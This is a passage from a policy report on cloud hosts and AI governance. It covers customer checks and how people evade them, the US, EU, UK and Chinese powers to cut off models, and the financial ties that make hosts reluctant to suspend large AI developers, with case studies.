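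If the report is right, the sellers' condition covers even a Chinese company that wants one chip, while the government's rule does not. A seller would understandably prefer a complete ban to counting TPP and tracing owners. But the condition depends on the neocloud knowing who its customers are. If a neocloud breaks its promise, the seller can refuse the next shipment but has no obvious way to take back the chips it has already delivered.

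The restrictions have also left data centres looking for new customers. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have come up for resale since the rule took effect, and the price of renting one fell by about 7% in a month, Stan reported. Data centres with idle chips have less reason to be selective about non-Chinese customers.

Nvidia reportedly tried to more directly influence who rents its chips. In July 2026 it began an AI Compute Partnership, in which it promises to rent capacity in new data centres and guarantees them a minimum revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these partners to lease its chips only to customers it approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals because partners resented the interference and some people inside the company feared an antitrust investigation.

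Nvidia denied the pause, and a spokesperson said the new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. That statement doesn't address whether Nvidia demanded to approve customers. A company that guarantees a data centre's revenue has a commercial interest in who the tenants are, so any approvals might have had more to do with credit and competition than with safety. They would also let one chipmaker keep a rival's customers, or a company it disliked, off a large share of the world's AI chips.

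### How customers get past the checks

The simplest way to stay unknown to the host is to rent from a reseller. The reseller passes KYC as a genuine business, and the host may never learn the names of the reseller's customers. RedVDS was such a reseller, and its customers were criminals. Stan reported that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Egan and Heim propose that hosts ask about a reseller's customers "where relevant", and the November rule covers "indirect" access, but in both cases the host depends heavily on what the reseller reports.

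People can also conceal who is behind an account by using a shell company, which has no real business. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A host that checked only a company's registration would learn very little about an owner who had used one of these firms.

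The US government has also had trouble finding out who owns companies. A rule that took effect in January 2024 required companies registered in the United States to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the registry is of little use to anyone checking an American shell company.

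In September 2025, BIS tried to deal with hidden ownership by extending its Entity List restrictions. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and the new rule also covered any foreign company they own at least half of. The stakes of several listed owners count together, according to Kharon, a firm that sells ownership data. BIS warned exporters about opaque structures and the lack of accurate ownership data in some countries. Six weeks after announcing the rule, BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

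Know-your-customer (KYC) checks do little against stolen accounts, because the identity the host verified is the victim's. The customers whose keys Storm-2139 used would have passed an identity check. Continuing to check account activity after sign-up is more useful. If a dentist's account starts generating thousands of images at night from another country, the host has reason to contact the dentist.

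The last way is to stay below the reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their deposits, which is called structuring. Congress made this a crime, but Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same thing by splitting a large project among different hosts. The November rule guards against one version of this by adding up the computing power of data centres that work as a single unit. A company could still spread its work across unconnected data centres, although that would make it much harder to train one large model.

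Someone running a harmful model that is already trained may use too few chips to reach a reporting threshold, even without splitting the work among providers. A 2023 post on the blog Interconnected argued that a threshold is the wrong trigger because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group that rented even a few chips. It suggested constantly checking hosts' customer lists against the government's blacklists and automatically reporting any unknown customer who suddenly starts using AI chips. That would catch more small users, but it would also report thousands of honest start-ups.

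### What banks get for the money

Banks offer the best evidence of how well KYC works and what it costs. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions figures cited by Egan and Heim. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it has an interest in making compliance look expensive. The figures also cover much more than identity checks. The US government's costs are far lower. Its 2024 budget included $229 million for FinCEN.

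The results look poor by comparison. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized less than 1% of such money, probably about 0.2%. That would be roughly $3 billion a year. The estimates are old and rough, and they don't count the criminals who gave up because a bank asked too many questions. Even so, they are discouraging for anyone who expects KYC to keep determined criminals out of the cloud.

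Banks also took a long time to comply. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks followed them. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led banks to file many more reports, and customers tried more often to avoid them. A KYC law for cloud providers would probably need similar penalties, particularly for neoclouds with expensive idle chips.

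Checking customers would in some ways be easier for cloud providers than for banks. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while Interconnected listed the cloud companies that mattered for AI in a single sentence in 2023. The largest already work with banks and know what auditors want. Egan and Heim's threshold would also limit the full checks to a handful of customers, who could easily afford them. The cost would be much higher if hosts had to verify everyone who rents a single chip, and small hosts would find it harder to bear than Amazon or Microsoft would.

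In other ways, cloud providers have a harder job than banks. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment it handles, so once it knows the customer, it can look for transactions that don't fit that customer. A company that rents out chips has no equivalent record of what a model tells people. Banks also have institutions that cloud providers lack. An international body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets common standards and names countries that fall short, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information about suspicious money.

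Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can also exclude honest customers. The warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest include network addresses in a country of concern and directors who currently work with research institutions there. An American biology company whose founder has a part-time post at a university in Shanghai could show both signs without having done anything wrong.

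## Can a government order a cloud provider to cut off a model?

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that lets the government order a cloud provider to switch off any model it considers dangerous. The United States can act against a model's developer through export controls, and the EU can do so through its AI Act. Both can also use sanctions to stop cloud providers from serving particular customers. A British bill that was still before Parliament in late November 2026 would let ministers give orders to data centres. Because the largest cloud providers and many leading developers are American, a US order can also cut off people in other countries.

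### Orders to developers and orders to hosts

An order to a developer can get a model removed from every cloud at once. In June 2026 the US government wrote only to Anthropic, and Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn from all three large clouds. This works only if the developer is within the government's reach, obeys the order and still controls the model. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b, because anyone may have a copy of the weights.

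An order to a cloud provider doesn't require the developer's cooperation, so it could stop an open-weight model running on rented machines. It would only work on that provider's machines, and the government would first have to find out which provider was hosting the model. A formal order can also let a provider suspend a customer when their contract would otherwise forbid it. For example, CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI for misuse on its own initiative, but it may do so when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.

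### The "is informed" letter

The Export Administration Regulations list the goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send abroad. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, normally adds to this list by publishing a rule. It can also privately inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

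The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that a phone call had not prompted the June letter and that the government had assessed the risks itself, S&P Global reported.

The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This had the same effect as a shutdown order because Anthropic had no licence and couldn't tell which users were foreign. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a rule against supplying military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national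 security.

The military-intelligence rule is a poor match for the letter. The letter covered all foreign nationals except US permanent residents, so a Canadian nurse would have needed a licence to have Fable 5 check her spelling. It also contained no explanation of how a military intelligence service would use the models.

### Is using a model an export?

The more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

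The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards. Particular answers might also count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. However, the letter named whole models rather than kinds of answers.

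A foreigner's use of technology inside the United States counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology to them. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the source code.

The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can learn a great deal from a model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so it would be odd to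 treat a model's answers more strictly.

This is a strong objection, and the House of Representatives seems to have seen the same gap. Rozenshtein says the House passed the Remote Access Security Act because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The Commerce Department kept its broad reading when it relaxed the rules on Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the department's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations from licences for exports "including deemed exports".

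No court has settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

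Even a company that sues in time has limited grounds. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. The company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company can also appeal within the department, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the department agrees to suspend it.

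### Could the letter go to a host?

BIS can send an "is informed" letter to any company whose exports it controls, so it could probably send one to AWS as well as to Anthropic. On Bedrock, AWS holds a copy of the weights and runs the model, so if giving a foreigner access to the model is an export, AWS is arguably one of the exporters.

In June, customers could not be sure that the letter to Anthropic would stop every copy of the two models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to either model through a managed service. It also warned that a company could itself be responsible if its foreign employees accessed a controlled model through its internal tools.

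A host would have at least as good a legal defence as Anthropic, because BIS has treated cloud computing itself as outside the regulations. The defence would be much weaker if the host wanted to copy secret weights to a data centre abroad, because that is an export in the ordinary sense.

The government can restrict hosts more easily when a customer works for a foreign military intelligence service. A separate part of the regulations limits the help Americans may give such users, including services as well as goods. In May 2025 BIS warned companies renting out AI chips that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also tell a host by letter that serving a particular customer requires a licence. That would avoid the argument over what counts as a release, but it would not help against an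 ordinary criminal.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that does not mention cloud providers or impose any duties on them. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

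The administration then used export controls to impose a licence anyway. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called them "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June order's procedure. So the scheme is less voluntary than its text suggests, at least for developers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

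### Sanctions

Sanctions are the clearest power the US government has over cloud providers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury publishes lists of the people and organisations affected. Every American company must stop dealing with those on the main list, and AWS or Microsoft can face penalties even for an accidental violation.

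Sanctions normally target people, not models. The US Treasury could list a foreign hacking group, and American hosts would have to close the group's accounts whatever software it was running. The Treasury could also list a foreign AI developer, which would probably force American marketplaces to stop selling that developer's models. It could not easily use sanctions law against an American company whose model harmed other Americans, because there would be no foreign interest.

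The act also forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. For this and other reasons, Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law an even weaker basis for the June directive than export controls. However, the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services.

Two cases from 2025 show how sanctions affect a host's customers. On 18 July, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the accounts within about a week and said it was talking to the EU about keeping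 the service going.

Microsoft did not publicly say which part of the EU's sanctions it thought applied. The sanctions forbid companies to give a listed organisation money or "economic resources", and it isn't obvious that an email account is one. They were still in force when Microsoft restored the service, so they probably hadn't clearly required the suspension. Microsoft seems to have cut off a large customer before examining the law, which is understandable given the penalties for breaching sanctions.

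In the other case, the United States had sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan being disconnected. If that is right, Microsoft and the court complied with the sanctions by removing one user, but Microsoft did not make clear who had closed his account.

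Neither case involved an AI model, but a host would face the same choice over a sanctioned company's access to one and would have just as little time to decide.

### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Despite the word "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

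The EU procedure is slower than the American one. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, and it may try to negotiate commitments with the developer before requesting a measure. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

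The act places these duties on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. For Claude, that is Anthropic, even when AWS runs the model on Bedrock. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude from Europe, Anthropic would have to tell its hosts to stop serving the model to European customers. For Amazon's own Nova models, Amazon would be both the provider and the host.

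National authorities also have power over finished AI products, such as a medical program built on a model. They can order companies in the supply chain, including distributors, to withdraw a dangerous product, usually within 15 working days. If there is a serious risk and nothing else works, the EU's 2019 market-surveillance rules also let them require internet companies to restrict access to a website or app. This is probably the closest EU product law comes to letting authorities order a host to shut down a model, though blocking access to the product might leave the model running.

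The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies directly to hosts, including cloud providers, but concerns illegal content. A host must let people report such content, and it can become liable if it knows about illegal material and doesn't act quickly. It must give the affected customer reasons for a removal or suspension. Courts and national authorities can order hosts to remove particular content under other laws, and the DSA sets out what such an order must contain. The DSA does not require hosts to monitor everything their customers store.

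These rules work well against a fake bank website that a criminal made with AI and stored on a rented server, but they are much less useful against the model that wrote it. A file of weights is rarely illegal in itself, and a model generates new answers rather than retrieving something the customer stored.

### Britain and China

Britain's main proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause with support from Conservative and Plaid Cymru colleagues. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.

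The clause would also require data centres to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, according to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Data-centre operators could ask the High Court to cancel enforcement action or award compensation.

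In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government's August amendments would instead let ministers order data centres and other important companies to restrict or remove a supplier's products on national-security grounds, adapting powers that Britain had used against Huawei. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. An AI developer might therefore not learn that a British data centre had dropped its model until the requests stopped.

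In October the government added a clause on AI itself. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. Smith criticises the lack of scrutiny and warns that more regulation could delay British access to the best models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November.

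China already has broad powers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, so the rules could cover a marketplace as well as a developer. These companies must stop illegal output and restrict or suspend users who break the law. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have Chinese network companies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

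### Comparing the powers

| Power | Whom it binds | Grounds | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | The company that receives it | Risk of military-intelligence use; controls on emerging technology | On receipt | Commerce Department; courts on limited grounds |
| US sanctions | All American companies, including hosts | The customer is on a list made under a foreign-threat emergency | On listing | Treasury, then courts |
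| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The developer | Breach of its duties or a serious systemic risk | Usually after at least ten working days | EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts | Content that is illegal under another law | The order sets the deadline | National courts |
| EU sanctions | Companies in the EU and others doing business there | The customer is on the EU's list | On publication | EU courts |
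| UK supplier orders (bill) | Data centres and other critical companies | National security | The minister decides | Probably judicial review |
| UK "last-resort" clause (proposal) | Data centres | AI compromises a network and creates a catastrophic risk | On the minister's order | High Court, against enforcement |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Illegal output or breach of the rules | The regulator decides | Administrative review or courts |

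The powers that let a government act fastest can be used only on narrow grounds. Suppose the company with the faulty medical model is American, rents its machines from AWS and has only American patients. Export controls and sanctions would not help, because nobody foreign is involved. If the program counted as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration might order the company to stop distributing it, but it is doubtful whether the order could bind AWS. If the company refused, the government would probably have to ask a judge for an injunction.

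Even Britain's "last-resort" clause would not cover this case. The model would be harming patients without compromising anyone's network.

### One government's order, everyone's service

The June directive cut off Fable 5 in countries whose governments had no say in the decision. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Similarly, Nayara, an Indian company, lost an American company's service because of a European law.

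A multinational host often finds it safest to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, especially if it can't reliably separate its customers. The DSA partly guards against this by limiting the territorial reach of removal orders to what is strictly necessary. The American letter, by contrast, covered foreigners wherever they were.

Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, because it may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the model too. But losing a model causes the same problem for a hospital that depends on it, whatever the motive.

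The shutdown renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", the idea that countries should control the models, computing power and data they depend on, and many politicians urged Europe to develop its own models faster. Sovereign clouds would provide the computing power. These are cloud services designed so that a foreign government can't easily switch them off or read their data. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from companies outside the bloc. On 3 June, nine days before the directive, the Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It is part of a package estimated to cost €422 billion over a decade, and the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble", and Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong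 standard of European sovereignty.

American hosts have offered safeguards of their own. In 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. In January 2026 AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany. EU residents operate it, and AWS designed it to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the world. These measures would help most if a dispute cut the connection to the United States. They give less protection against an order to the parent company, because American courts can punish it for disobeying.

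British MPs have been more cautious. In June they voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required a national strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

Hosting Fable 5 in a European data centre would not have kept it available either, because Anthropic would still have had to withdraw it. To be safe from such an order, a customer needs a model that the foreign government can't recall, such as one from the French company Mistral or an open-weight model the customer has already downloaded. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested to Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller models that need less computing power. Local hosting would also make it easier for European governments to stop a harmful model themselves, because they could order a company on their own territory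 to shut it down.

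## Why do providers hesitate to act against paying customers?

The largest cloud providers own big stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and have contracts with them worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so cutting off either developer would be very expensive. Providers also worry about scaring away other customers with a mistaken suspension, or appearing to sabotage a competitor. They hesitate much less over small customers. None of the largest providers appears to have suspended a leading AI developer on its own initiative, but there are too few public cases to prove that money is the reason.

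### What Anthropic and OpenAI are worth to their hosts

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The revenue, about $109 million a day, includes OpenAI's cloud bills and a share of its sales. Railway, whose account Google suspended by mistake in May 2026, paid Google less in a year than OpenAI brought Microsoft in a day.

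Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to a summary of its filings by Game Industry Library. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would lose sales and damage its investment, and it might have trouble collecting the debt.

Much of the revenue Microsoft expects also depends on OpenAI, which promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog, the revenue that business customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned. When an analyst asked on the earnings call whether this was too concentrated, Microsoft's managers answered that the other 55% came from many industries and regions and had grown by 28% in a year, according to StatementDog's transcript.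 The backlog had reached $677 billion by the end of September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, which don't give OpenAI's current share.

Amazon has invested in both developers. Its first $8 billion investment in Anthropic was worth more than $70 billion by April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Estimates put Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms, which would be worth $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's later valuation of $965 billion, according to the Miami Herald. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of income from outside its ordinary business, mostly because its Anthropic stake had risen in value, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) found. That was more than AWS's total sales of $46 billion in the following quarter. However, the gain is unrealized until Amazon sells its shares.

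Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). An Amazon filing records an agreement to invest $35 billion more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned an estimated 14% of Anthropic before committing another $40 billion in April.

Anthropic expects to pay AWS about $110 billion over roughly ten years, according to a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus, cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon Is Both Landlord And Shareholder In Anthropic’s Giant Cloud Bet*. AWS's total backlog is $578 billion, according to Bao, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the backlog includes all of Anthropic's $110 billion, Anthropic accounts for about 19% of it. OpenAI has also promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips, so the two developers together probably account for more. AWS still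 seems less dependent on Anthropic than Microsoft is on OpenAI.

Hosts have already spent much of the money they expect to recover from these customers. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, mostly in AWS. Over the 12 months to September, it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. A host that cut off a major developer could be left with whole buildings of idle chips. SpaceX would have this problem at its Colossus 1 data centre, where Anthropic rents all the capacity.

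But chips are scarce, which reduces the threat. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the new capacity almost immediately. AWS could probably find new customers for a suspended developer's machines, though few companies could quickly take over several gigawatts of capacity. The developer might also move its business permanently to a competitor.

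Owning part of a developer can also make a host more careful. Amazon would lose a lot of money if a Claude model caused a disaster, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic fixing dangerous faults. It would probably prefer to raise them privately, since a public suspension would lower Anthropic's value. But it can't simply order Anthropic to act, because its preferred shares carry no votes. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* describes this as the usual way for cloud companies to invest in developers without controlling them. Amazon told Fortune that its investment in Anthropic is separate from their commercial relationship, but outsiders can't check this.

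### The cost of a mistake

Standard contracts limit the damages a host owes for a mistaken suspension, so the greater risk is to its reputation. Google lost its place as Railway's main provider, and other companies that read about the outage may have reconsidered how much they depended on one provider.

The public is also much more likely to notice when a host wrongly suspends a customer than when it leaves a harmful model running. A suspended company knows whom to blame and can tell its customers and the press. The victims of a harmful model may never learn which company hosted it. Patients who took a wrong dose on the advice of a faulty medical model, for example, would blame the model's seller or their doctor. A host that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence, even when waiting is likely to do more harm overall.

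### Should a cloud be neutral?

Hosts that sell many developers' models want to appear neutral between them. Jassy has predicted that Bedrock could become as big as EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He expects that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of customers' work, and that most customers will use several. If AWS became known for removing models, developers might keep their best ones elsewhere, and customers would hesitate to build on Bedrock.

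Providers can also defend neutrality on principle. An electricity company supplies a factory without judging its products, and leaves any crimes there to the police and courts. A host usually can't see whether a model on a rented machine is doing harm. It has no special knowledge of medicine or elections, and nobody chose it to settle disputes about them. If it served everyone until a court or regulator objected, customers would know when they could be cut off, and unpopular ones would not have to worry about losing service because of a public campaign.

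The comparison with electricity companies has a serious weakness, because they generally have a duty to supply anyone who pays, on terms overseen by a regulator, while cloud providers reserve the right to turn customers away. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in 2025 that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to sell and to whom. A host that claims this freedom when choosing customers can't easily claim to be neutral when one of them causes harm.

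The case for neutrality is stronger when a host only rents out machines. On a marketplace, the host chooses which models to offer, often runs them itself and may filter their answers, so it has already made many judgements about acceptable AI before it considers a suspension.

Most of the large hosts also compete with the developers they serve. If Google withdrew Claude from its cloud on safety grounds, many customers would probably switch to Gemini in the same catalogue. Even if Google's engineers were right about the danger, Anthropic could accuse Google of using safety as an excuse. That accusation would be harder to dismiss than Parler's claim that AWS was helping Twitter, because Google profits directly when customers choose Gemini. Google's stake in Anthropic would be some evidence of good faith, since Google would also lose money if Anthropic did.

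### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), the Guardian investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Amnesty International identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, and says its system stored and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

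After complaints from employees and the public about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms. Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company accepted that the new allegations were more precise and that its standard terms forbid this kind of surveillance.

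On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. The review was still under way but had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft continued its other business with the ministry and its work on Israel's cybersecurity.

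Part of the delay came from Microsoft's promises to customers. Smith wrote that customers' trust in Microsoft to protect their privacy has "business value", and that the reviewers never opened the ministry's files. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. Microsoft presumably had much of this information in May, but it didn't see the significance until journalists told it what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

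The case is therefore only partial evidence that providers are reluctant to act. Microsoft acted against a government customer without a court order and publicly announced the decision. But it took weeks, and it acted only after a major newspaper had published the allegations and Microsoft employees had protested. A less newsworthy abuse might never have led to a second review.

Unit 8200 may have already moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian reported that the unit seemed to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

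### Grok's sexualised images

Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce around 3 million sexualised images of people who had not consented. About 23,000 of the images probably showed children, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, made Grok, and X published its images.

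Microsoft had added Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini to its marketplace, handled the billing and gave them the same service guarantees as other models it hosted, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*. Oracle, another large cloud provider, had announced in June 2025 that it would also offer Grok. Neither company appears to have suspended Grok or said publicly what it did about the images. They may have raised the matter with xAI privately, or checked that their own customers could not make such pictures.

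Their silence is weak evidence of whether they would stop a harmful deployment, because they probably couldn't have stopped this one. The images came from the chatbot on X, and xAI ran its own data centre in Memphis. If Microsoft had withdrawn Grok 3 from its marketplace, its customers would have lost a model and people on X would have kept making the images. Microsoft could still have withdrawn Grok in protest, which would have cost xAI some sales and embarrassed it. But a host that wants to be neutral has good reason not to punish a developer for its conduct elsewhere.

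Most of the pressure came from governments. Malaysia and Indonesia had imposed bans by 11 January. A few days later, after criticism from many countries, X announced that Grok would no longer create images of real people undressed wherever such images are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). The announcement came more than two weeks after the surge began. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention.

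Companies with some influence over X were also slow to use it. According to Futurism, The Atlantic asked many of X's investors whether they endorsed this use of Grok, and none answered. *Grok sexual deepfake scandal* recounts that a campaign called Get Grok Gone criticised Apple and Google for keeping the X and Grok apps in their app stores, although both companies' policies forbid such images. Apple and Google had more power than the cloud providers here, because removing the apps would have made Grok harder for new users to get.

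### Why did Amazon report Anthropic's model?

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a flaw in Claude Fable 5, which seems to contradict the idea that financial ties keep hosts quiet. Axios asked why Amazon would "strike such a disruptive blow" against a company in which it had invested so much.

Amazon may have acted out of public duty. It told Anthropic first, as a responsible researcher would, and Jassy's warning also covered other companies' models. But the flaw appears to have been minor, so Amazon either misjudged it or had another reason to treat it as urgent.

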